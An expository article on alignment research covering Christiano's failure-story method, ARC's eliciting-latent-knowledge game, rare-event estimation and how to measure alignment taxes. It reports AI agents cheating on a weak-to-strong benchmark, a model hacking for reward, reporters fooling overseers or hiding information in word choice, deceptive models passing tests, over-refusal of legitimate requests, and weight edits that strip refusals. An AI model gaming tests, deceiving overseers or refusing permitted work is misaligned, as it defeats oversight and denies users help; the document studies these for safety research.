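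The proposal then fails whether or not the overseers use the model. If they use it, it may lead them to choose a plan that works by hacking the cameras, and the assistants cannot look inside the model to find out. If they refuse to use it, they lose economically valuable predictions and fall short of the reference system.

Christiano's next proposal was *imitative generalization*. Training would search only for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and pick the one that lets them predict the data best. He tried to refute this with an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. Such an AI could predict a video by reading the bits off the simulated computer that stores it, without ever identifying which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would favor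 models without it.

He then found that this story contradicted itself, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. He repaired it by supposing that the AI reasons approximately, as any real one must, and noting that it might still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones or simply alien. He judged that this could happen and went back to improving the proposal.

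A researcher who can't find a failure story adds more detail to the algorithm, which makes failures easier to find. If the researcher still can't find one once the algorithm is described precisely, they implement it. If every known algorithm fails, the researcher can reexamine the failure stories and may find an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. The stories might also combine into an argument that alignment is impossible under certain conditions, which Christiano would count as a useful result. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

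He insists on the worst case partly for practical reasons. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in general, and a researcher can use very simple imaginary cases. The method also does not require knowing how neural networks will change as they grow.

### The vault and the human simulator

The best-known use of this procedure is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report presents it as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which the strategy fails.

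Their imaginary system, the SmartVault, protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and moving parts. It works much like the 2018 planner. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the forecasts, and the system searches for actions with high ratings. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People watching the predicted video would still see a diamond and rate it highly.

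The predictor's internal calculations, however, must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft. The problem is to extract that information. The builder adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder's simplest strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so its tampering attempts are obvious and people can label every answer correctly. The builder hopes a reporter that learns to answer honestly in these cases will also do so when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

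The breaker then describes a case in which this fails. The predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables connected by probabilities, and people reason with a different one. The predictor might have a variable for the material at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. The builder wants training to produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that works out where the diamond is from what the predictor has inferred about each point in space, and reports it.

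But training might produce a *human simulator*. This reporter takes the actions and the predicted video, calculates what a person would believe after seeing them, and answers with that. In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. In the hard cases, the human simulator says the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled into thinking so. If the people who label the data make occasional mistakes, training will even favor the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

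Christiano and colleagues think nobody knows which reporter training would produce, and that this is enough to reject the strategy. They do not claim that it would produce the human simulator.

The breaker can also win by showing that a strategy requires too much computation. In another round, the builder has AI assistants do science for people until people understand the world as well as the predictor does and can label the hard cases themselves. The breaker generously grants that the assistants are honest and capable, but replies that training a network may take much less computation than gaining the same knowledge through science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might take far less computation to train than an AI that can explain why each protein folds as it does.

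A solution may use only slightly more computation than training the reference system. If training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and teaching people what it has learned would take 5,000, a builder with a budget of 110 units would have to stop while people still understood only part of it. A reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, answer every training question correctly, and still miss any tampering that depends on facts they never learned. The strategy might work with an unlimited budget, but it fails under the limit set by the reference system.

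The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The announcement groups about 90 percent of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, since honest answers should be informative. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals the trick defeated. Some entrants blocked the trick by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. A reporter would then have to hide its information in answers about things nobody can check, such as events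 on the dark side of the moon. ARC still didn't consider these proposals solutions, but gave them prizes because the breaker had to make a further pessimistic assumption to defeat them.

### How much does a failure story prove?

Real neural networks do not do inference in a single Bayes net or simulate the world atom by atom. A developer might reasonably ask why a hypothetical example of such a network should be evidence against a method that works on real ones.

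Christiano replied that complicated thinking probably contains many of the features of simple thinking. A powerful model will take some steps that resemble logical deduction and others that resemble updating probabilities or modeling physics. A larger and messier network is more likely to contain some piece that is easy to understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such pieces. He had seen no alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, so he doubted that a method that failed on simple models would succeed on messy ones. He did reject stories that assume a model too weak to understand language or roughly what people want.

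This is a good reason to take the stories seriously, but it does not show how likely they are. Suppose one method would fail in 2 percent of the situations that researchers consider plausible and another in 60 percent. The procedure rejects both, but a developer who had to choose one this year would care a great deal about the difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges this limit, calling the problem unsolved in the worst case and adding that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

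Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty. He thought the one basic reason to worry about any algorithm is that its designers can't fully control what the model learns or how it behaves in new circumstances. A breaker could always say that the designers overlooked some circumstance where the model's learned rule fails, and that this circumstance then occurred. This story seemed to meet Christiano's standard of plausibility, but it would defeat every proposal without teaching anyone anything.

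Christiano answered that he starts from roughly that story and tries to make it concrete by asking what rule the model learned, why training would favor it, and why it would lead to a disaster. Sometimes the details contradict each other, as they did with the atom-by-atom simulation, and he drops or repairs the story. Since he can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, he stops after a limited number of details and decides whether the story is plausible enough, which he agreed takes discretion. Shah still did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments. Because the method's results depend on such judgments, two careful researchers could examine the same algorithm and disagree about whether anyone had refuted it.

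Researchers who find no failure story for an algorithm may also have missed one. Christiano expected the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a problem, rather than on a proof. He thought that experiments could still reveal failures nobody had anticipated. He also pointed out that early cryptographers worked in a similar way, telling stories about how someone might learn a secret before they arrived at exact definitions of security. Alignment researchers may not reach such exact definitions, because their stories involve the whole world and can't be as precise as stories about a code.

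Evidence since then has made some of the stories look less far-fetched. Christiano (2026) wrote in *returning to arc* that a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward would only need to be smarter, with no conceptual change, to become one that tries to take over a government. This supports the story about corrupted readings, in which a system gets a high score by illegitimate means. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future network would reason in concepts that people can't translate, which the harder counterexamples assume.

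Existing methods of alignment and control all fail in the worst case, but Christiano put the chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at only 20 to 30 percent. He also changed his mind about priorities, and now thinks that most alignment work should build scientific understanding of how models behave, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods.

### Matching random sampling

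ARC has since changed what it tries to match, and now uses random sampling as the standard for its estimates of how networks behave. Its researchers previously had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Work on eliciting latent knowledge had a related problem. The visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) thought the idea made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

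Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model *M* will do something catastrophic. The developer builds a detector *C* that outputs 1 for a catastrophic response and 0 for any other, so the average value of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs *x* is the probability of a catastrophe. The developer could estimate this average by trying many random inputs, but if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million trials will probably include none, leaving the developer with no failures to train against.

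A method that used the model's structure could do much better. ARC's example is a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who didn't know the structure would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see it happen, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total.

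The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that such methods always exist. If a developer averages 1/ε² random samples of a network's output, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 samples and an error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. Under the conjecture, for every type of network, some estimator achieves an error at least this small in a running time of the same order. The estimator receives the network's parameters and an explanation of their structure, which cannot be much longer than the parameters. The explanation could be as hard for people to understand as the network, since only the estimator has to use it.

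An explanation could succeed just by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an additional random input, called a context, and requires the estimator to do well on average across contexts. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list every answer.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the structure of the network, and may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0 for a network with about a million possible inputs. The estimator runs the network on 100 of them, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its answer only for the inputs it had tried, and would report about 0.0001 unless it had an explanation for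 the pattern. This restriction matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers test and badly on others.

Random sampling estimates a number, whereas Christiano's original reference was an AI that somebody might deploy. An estimator that beats sampling is a better measuring tool, but it does not show that a safe AI can keep up with an unsafe one. Sampling is a convenient standard because researchers can check by proof or experiment whether they have matched it, without having to judge whether a story is plausible. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the principle could also supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

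In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that passes numbers through a series of layers. They estimated the average output of networks with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The summary includes averages and the relationships between pairs of neurons, and it can include relationships among three or more for greater accuracy.

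For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which matter most for preventing catastrophes.

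However, these networks were untrained, and the proof also assumes a fixed number of layers, a particular class of activation functions (the operations that each neuron applies) and a sufficiently small error. A trained network contains structure that a random one lacks, and an estimator that ignores that structure can be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record the structure as it appears during training, so that the estimator gains each fact when the model learns it. This is ARC's answer to the counterexample about science and gradient descent, because the overseer would have the model's knowledge without having to rediscover it. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type.

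The corrupted camera also remains a problem. A model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it, and a precise estimate of how often a fooled detector raises the alarm would be of little use. ARC hopes to find a way to tell whether an outcome looks good for the right reasons, but nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organization about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *returning to arc*, he says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

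Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, its researchers think that producing an explanation of a network might take as much computation as training it. They call this an alignment tax of 100 percent and consider it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Developers would use the explanation to train the network, then deploy the network without it, so the network need not be larger or slower than an unaligned rival. It would meet Christiano's 2018 condition on size and speed, but doubling the computation for training is hard to describe as using only slightly more resources.

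## In what units can the capability cost of safety be measured?

The Alignment Research Center's alignment tax of 100 percent is a share of training computation. A model's loss of 5 points on a programming test is also an alignment tax, but it is measured in a different unit. Nobody can add the two without deciding what a point is worth. Researchers have divided up alignment taxes in several ways and proposed at least three measures of lost performance.

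### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which draws on his work at OpenAI, separates three kinds of alignment tax. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

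Two earlier classifications describe how well a safe system competes. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, compares a system with its rivals on performance, cost (to build, to run or both) and date (how soon someone can create it). Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses two categories. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead, and *performance competitiveness* if the finished product would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

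| What the developer gives up | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the finished system | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Money and labor to build it | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Money to run it | Performance tax, when stated as extra computation | Cost | Performance, if the price rules out some uses |
| Time before release | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training |

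The classifications match on ability and mostly match on delay, but they differ on running costs. If a safe model needs two attempts to produce an answer as good as the unaligned model's first, Leike calls the extra attempt a performance tax, while Kokotajlo would say the model is less cost-competitive.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Hubinger also compare the safe system with different things. Suppose safety training makes a model miss 6 percent of the problem clauses in a contract instead of 5 percent. Leike would call this a performance tax, because the same model did better before the training. Kokotajlo would compare the safe model with others a law firm could buy, and if the best of those missed 8 percent, the safe model would be very performance-competitive. Hubinger would ask whether missing 6 percent is good enough for reviewing contracts.

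The development cost of aligning a model may not grow with the model's size. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. He thought that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort, so the tax would shrink as a share of the total, as Christiano wanted. But he also expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models, with more money at stake. The time tax had fallen from about nine months to three as OpenAI reused its code and data, though he warned that more capable models would eventually need new techniques.

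A developer can often reduce one cost by accepting more of another. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each safety training step that would worsen performance on a small set of general tasks. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and lowered an instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3. Their method took 67 minutes longer and left the score 5.7 points higher, at 63.0. However, the resulting model scored about 3 points lower than the ordinarily trained one on a test of refusing harmful requests. Part of the capability advantage may therefore have come from slightly reduced safety, so a fair comparison of two methods has to hold safety constant or report it too.

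### Score difference

The simplest measure of a performance tax is the difference between two scores on the same test suite:

performance tax = unaligned model's score − safer model's score

A model that falls from 72 to 69 has a tax of 3 points.

Researchers usually want one figure for many test suites, and the way they average can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues gave a Llama model two rounds of standard safety training and reported an average gain of 19.74 percent across ten test suites, yet the model's instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3. They averaged percentage changes across both safety and capability tests, so a rise from 15.8 to 59.4 on one safety test counts as a gain of 276 percent. On the six tests of general capability, the same model lost an average of 6.3 points. Sun and colleagues tell readers to rely on the individual scores.

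A point is also worth more in some parts of the scale than in others. A model that falls from 98 to 96 percent makes twice as many mistakes as before, while one that falls from 52 to 50 percent makes only about 4 percent more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to correct for this. They fitted a formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 test suites:

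score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the difficulty of the test suite. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The curve is steep around that point and nearly flat close to 0 and 100 percent, so moving a score near 100 percent by one point takes a large change in capability.

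Solving for capability gives C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where *s* is the score as a fraction. On a test suite with a slope of 1, a 2-point drop from 98 to 96 percent means losing 0.71 units of capability, while the same drop from 52 to 50 percent means losing 0.08. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the first loss equals nearly 16 months of progress and the second less than 2 months.

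These units also convert into the length of tasks a model can handle. Ho and colleagues found that a model's *time horizon*, the time a human would need for tasks the model completes at a given success rate, is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability in these units. A safety measure that reduced capability by 0.1 units would therefore shorten the time horizon by about 31 percent. This is easier to picture than a loss of 0.1 units, but the formula comes from comparing different models and may not hold for one model before and after safety training.

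The correction is least reliable for scores near the top of the scale, where it matters most. If an answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model will score below 100 percent, and the formula will misjudge differences between high scores. A test suite can also be too easy or too hard to reveal any difference. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both do very well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and that GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on the difficult problems of FrontierMath. A developer who finds no performance tax on such a test suite has learned almost nothing about whether one exists.

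The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images. If safety training damaged only one skill, the damage would be just as hard to describe with a single number.

### Compute equivalent

Leike thought it more natural to measure a performance tax by the computation needed to undo it, because computation has a price. If the unaligned model has performance *Z* on some task and the aligned model has a lower performance *Z′*, the tax is the extra inference computation (computation spent on running the model) that brings the aligned model back up to *Z*:

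T = 100 × (computation the aligned model needs to reach Z − original computation) / original computation

One way to use more computation is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a person or program picks the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it writes two answers where the unaligned model writes one, so the tax is 100 percent.

Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10 percent to get a tax of 40 percent, but his own definition gives 30 percent. Out of 100 tasks, the model answers 90 once and 10 four times, for a total of 130 answers, 30 more than the unaligned model writes. Leike counts all four answers as extra, including the one the model would have written anyway. The same method would give best-of-2 on every task a tax of 200 percent instead of 100 percent. In general, a model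 that needs best-of-*n* on a fraction *f* of tasks has a tax of 100 × *f*(*n* − 1) percent.

The compute equivalent can rank safety measures differently from the score difference. Suppose each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and a perfect checker always picks a right answer if there is one. A model that is right with probability *p* on one attempt then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ on *n* attempts. Two attempts restore the original accuracy both of a model that safety training lowered from 75 to 50 percent and of one that it lowered from 99 to 90 percent. Both models need twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent, although the first lost 25 points and the second lost 9.

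Real checkers make mistakes, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines what happens when an imperfect reward model picks the answer. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that one of them is a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly, and performance can stop improving or get worse. The aligned model may then never reach *Z*, in which case its tax has no finite value. A better checker could make the tax finite again without any change to the model. The compute equivalent therefore depends on both the model and the checker, so developers should say which checker they used.

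Researchers also use training computation as a unit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a way of confining a model's knowledge of biology to particular parameters, and found that the method needed extra training computation to predict text on other subjects equally well. This applies Leike's idea to training, where the developer needs the extra computation only once instead of every time someone uses the model.

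Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the same unit for a capability they wanted to remove. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical tokens (words and pieces of words) from the training data, then estimated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model did. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

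A developer who kept training larger models on the filtered data would probably need more than 7,000 times as much training to restore the lost knowledge, because the ratio grew with the size of the model. The ratio measures how far behind a model is, but may not show what it would take to close the gap.

### Performance gap recovered

An 8-point score difference is serious if the stronger model was only 10 points better than a much cheaper one, and less so if it was 60 points better. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) accounts for the size of that gap. It comes from research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, which studies how well a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this setup as a substitute for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

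They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used its predictions, including its mistakes, to train a larger one. They also trained the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with ideal supervision. They called the small model's score the weak performance and the score with ideal supervision the strong ceiling. The score that the larger model achieved with weak supervision usually falls between them:

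PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the larger model scores 72 after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. It would be 1 if the larger model reached the ceiling despite weak supervision, and 0 if it did no better than its supervisor. The ordinary score difference, ceiling − achieved, equals (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak), which here is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

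The PGR depends heavily on the weak model's score. If that score had been 40 and the other two had stayed the same, the PGR would have risen to 0.8, even though the larger model would have been just as far below its ceiling. Researchers therefore can't compare PGRs from different pairs of models as though they were percentages of the same thing.

The PGR is also invalid when a weak model outperforms the strong ceiling, as some did in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024). One ceiling in the same experiments was an accuracy of 12.6 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, so a model could get a perfect PGR while answering seven out of eight problems incorrectly. The PGR is negative when a strong model does worse than its weak supervisor, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found in 11 of 19 cases involving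 different kinds of image corruption.

Researchers were still using PGR in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days.

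The score was much less impressive elsewhere. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming, and their second-best method made programming performance worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also sometimes cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor altogether. Anthropic disqualified such entries, which would otherwise have earned a high PGR without showing anything about learning from weak supervision.

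In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) applied a similar fraction to safety: (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline), where the baseline is the original model's safety score and the optimum is a perfect score. They treated capability separately, rejecting a method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's.

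A check like this puts an upper bound on the performance tax but doesn't measure it, and the bound depends on the number of questions. With 500 questions and an original score of 80 percent, for example, the confidence interval runs from about 76.5 to 83.5 percent. A model could lose about 7 points and still pass, because the top of its own interval would reach the bottom of the original's. A developer who reads that a method "preserved capability" needs to know how large a loss the test could have missed.

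### Refusals, rare failures and lost abilities

None of these measures detects a cost that the tests don't cover. The usual tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge contain few requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, and gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. He also points out that standard tests miss a benefit of alignment, which is that aligned models are easier to use than pretrained ones because they try to help.

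Rathi and Radford found a large difference in refusals between models that had done equally well on non-medical multiple-choice questions. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had been filtered of only medical tokens learned to do this, but the one whose data had been filtered of whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have missed that the second model was close to useless as an assistant.

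Random tests usually miss rare failures, and those they catch hardly change the score. Suppose a safety measure makes an agent abandon one job in 10,000 halfway through, leaving a company's payroll half processed. If a suite of 1,000 tasks includes one such failure, the score falls by a tenth of a point, as much as it would for a spelling mistake that makes an answer wrong. An average score also understates the harm done by the unaligned system, because a catastrophe counts as one failed task. Developers have to estimate the frequency and the damage separately, and the score gives them no way to convert catastrophes into test points.

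The compute equivalent fails as a measure when an ability is missing altogether. After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model scored close to chance on medical exams. If it guesses at random on questions with four possible answers, ten attempts will include the right one about 94 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, the model would appear to have regained its medical knowledge for a tax of 900 percent, but the checker would be supplying all of that knowledge. More attempts also don't help when a rule forbids the action itself. In the particle accelerator example, the overseers reject any design they can't understand, so they would have to reject all of the agent's designs even if it produced a thousand good ones.

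## Which unaligned model should an experiment compare against?

A performance tax is a difference between two models, so a different choice of unaligned counterpart can change the size of the tax and even its sign. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 on a test suite. Its developer trains one copy to follow instructions, which produces a helpful-only model (one that has not learned to refuse harmful requests) with a score of 80. Another copy gets the same training plus safety training, and scores 76. The safety-trained model is 16 points better than the pretrained model and 4 points worse than the helpful-only one. (These scores are invented.)

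Only the 4-point loss measures the effect of safety training. The 16-point gain combines that loss with a 20-point gain from learning to follow instructions. Most researchers don't have all three models, so they use whatever counterpart they can download or build.

### Pretrained models and finished releases

A comparison with the pretrained model measures the effect of everything done after pretraining. That can be useful, but it makes improvements from other data look like effects of safety training.

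*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 models an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average success rate of attacks fell from 34.1 to 6.6 percent, while the average score on general tests rose from 47.6 to 73.1. This score also rose from 29.8 to 58.6 for a smaller model and from 70.3 to 77.1 for a larger one.

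These apparently large negative taxes may come from practice that the pretrained models didn't have. The extra training mixed safety prompts with ordinary tasks such as mathematics, and it included complete answers with the reasoning behind them. A copy trained only on the ordinary tasks would be a better counterpart, and if it scored above 73.1, the safety data would have lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues did leave two general test suites out of their main average because those suites shared sources with the training data. They also fine-tuned both kinds of model on instructions and found that their own models still resisted attacks better, but they claim only that general capability stayed strong.

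Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's. Their experiments, however, start from the Instruct versions of Llama and Qwen and measure losses against those. The Instruct models could already follow instructions and had already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiments measure only the ability lost in one more round of safety training. They miss any ability lost in the original round, because that loss lowers both scores.

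Starting from a finished release can also hide the benefit of a safety method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a new training method first on models without refusal behavior and then on the original releases. The original releases already refused almost everything in the safety tests, which left little room for improvement. On one test, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses 0.2 percent of the time after standard training and 0.0 percent after the new method. A developer who measured the tax in this setting might find a real loss of capability and almost no gain in safety.

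### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training, provided it had the same starting point and the same instruction training as the safe model. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that developers keep such models private and typically build them for adversarial testing, not as clean controls, so a helpful-only model may still have learned some safety behavior. It may also have had less refinement than the finished product, in which case the comparison would underestimate how much capability is lost to safety training.

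Researchers can train a helpful model of their own. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained copies of four open-weight models for helpfulness, safety or both. The training used ToolEmu, a suite of 144 tasks in which an agent does jobs such as updating a patient's medication with simulated tools. Plaut measured changes in safety against the copies trained only for helpfulness, because the scores of the original releases reflected their developers' decisions. This made sense for Plaut's question, which was how much of the gain from safety training survives later training for helpfulness. (On average, 84 percent did.)

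The same counterpart would exaggerate a performance tax. Suppose that on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, the original release scores 2.3 for helpfulness, the helpfulness-trained copy 2.6 and the safety-trained copy 2.1. The safety-trained copy is 0.5 points below the helpful copy but only 0.2 below the release. The other 0.3 points come from practice that the safety-trained copy never had. (These scores are also invented.)

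### Models with their refusals removed

If a finished model has open weights, researchers can edit the weights so that the model mostly stops refusing. The edited model can still follow instructions, and making it requires no new training data. However, the edit may damage other abilities, which would make the safety-trained model look better by comparison. It may also leave some refusals in place, along with any loss of reasoning ability that safety training caused. The comparison is therefore a better measure of the capability lost to refusals than of the total capability lost to safety training.

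Yoon and colleagues used this kind of counterpart to test whether safety training makes models less useful in some languages than in others. They rejected pretrained models because those often fail to produce a coherent conversation. They also did not fine-tune the edited models to repair any damage, since the new data would have affected the answers too.

They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B on 300 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. They chose these because ordinary tests rarely trigger a model's safety behavior. GPT-4o translated the requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then compared the two models' answers for helpfulness, judging each pair in both orders. Their "Safety Cost" is the edited model's win rate, so 50 percent means that neither model won more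 often overall.

| Model | Safety Cost in English (percent) | Average extra cost in the other five languages (points) | Extra cost among answers of similar length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more from safety training than English speakers do. The results show this clearly for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference on average and Qwen3 shows the opposite. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to its safety training often failing to take effect outside English. Their figures give this explanation little support, because Qwen3 responded unsafely to about 7 percent of harmful requests both in English and, on average, in the other five languages.

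The English column also shows how much the choice of counterpart matters. The judge usually preferred the safety-trained Gemma to the edited one, even though the safety-trained version refused 22 of the 100 hardest requests in English and the edited version refused none. Damage from the edit is a more likely explanation than a negative tax. On ordinary multilingual tests, the edit lowered Gemma's average from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5. But damage on those tests can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 lost less than a point and the judge still strongly preferred its original version in English.

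Answer length may explain more. In English, the edited Gemma's answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the original's. The ratio was 0.81 for Qwen2.5, 0.96 for Llama and 1.26 for Qwen3, and the models rank in the same order by Safety Cost. In one of the study's examples, both models explained how to test a security camera, and the judge preferred the edited model's 14 steps to the original's 10 because they were more comprehensive. When the researchers kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the extra Safety Cost outside English shrank by about 30 percent.

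The comparison between languages is more reliable than the capability cost measured in any one language, because damage the edit does equally to every language cancels out. On the ordinary tests, the edit hurt Gemma somewhat more in the other languages than in English. That would make the edited model less likely to win in those languages, so it can't explain why the model won more often. Yoon and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger safety behavior. The extra cost fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5. But they also used a different system prompt, without the main experiment's instruction to be concise, so these changes may not be due only to the type of request.

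The researchers acknowledge that removing refusals may affect other abilities, and say the ideal experiment would train models from scratch with and without safety data. They could not do this for the released models because it was too expensive and the developers have not published their safety data. The edit was also much less effective at removing safe behavior from some models than from others. In English, the edited Gemma responded unsafely to 84 percent of harmful requests, but the edited Llama did so for only 30 percent. Llama may appear to have lost no ability from safety training partly because the edited version it was compared with was still fairly safe.

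### Twin training runs

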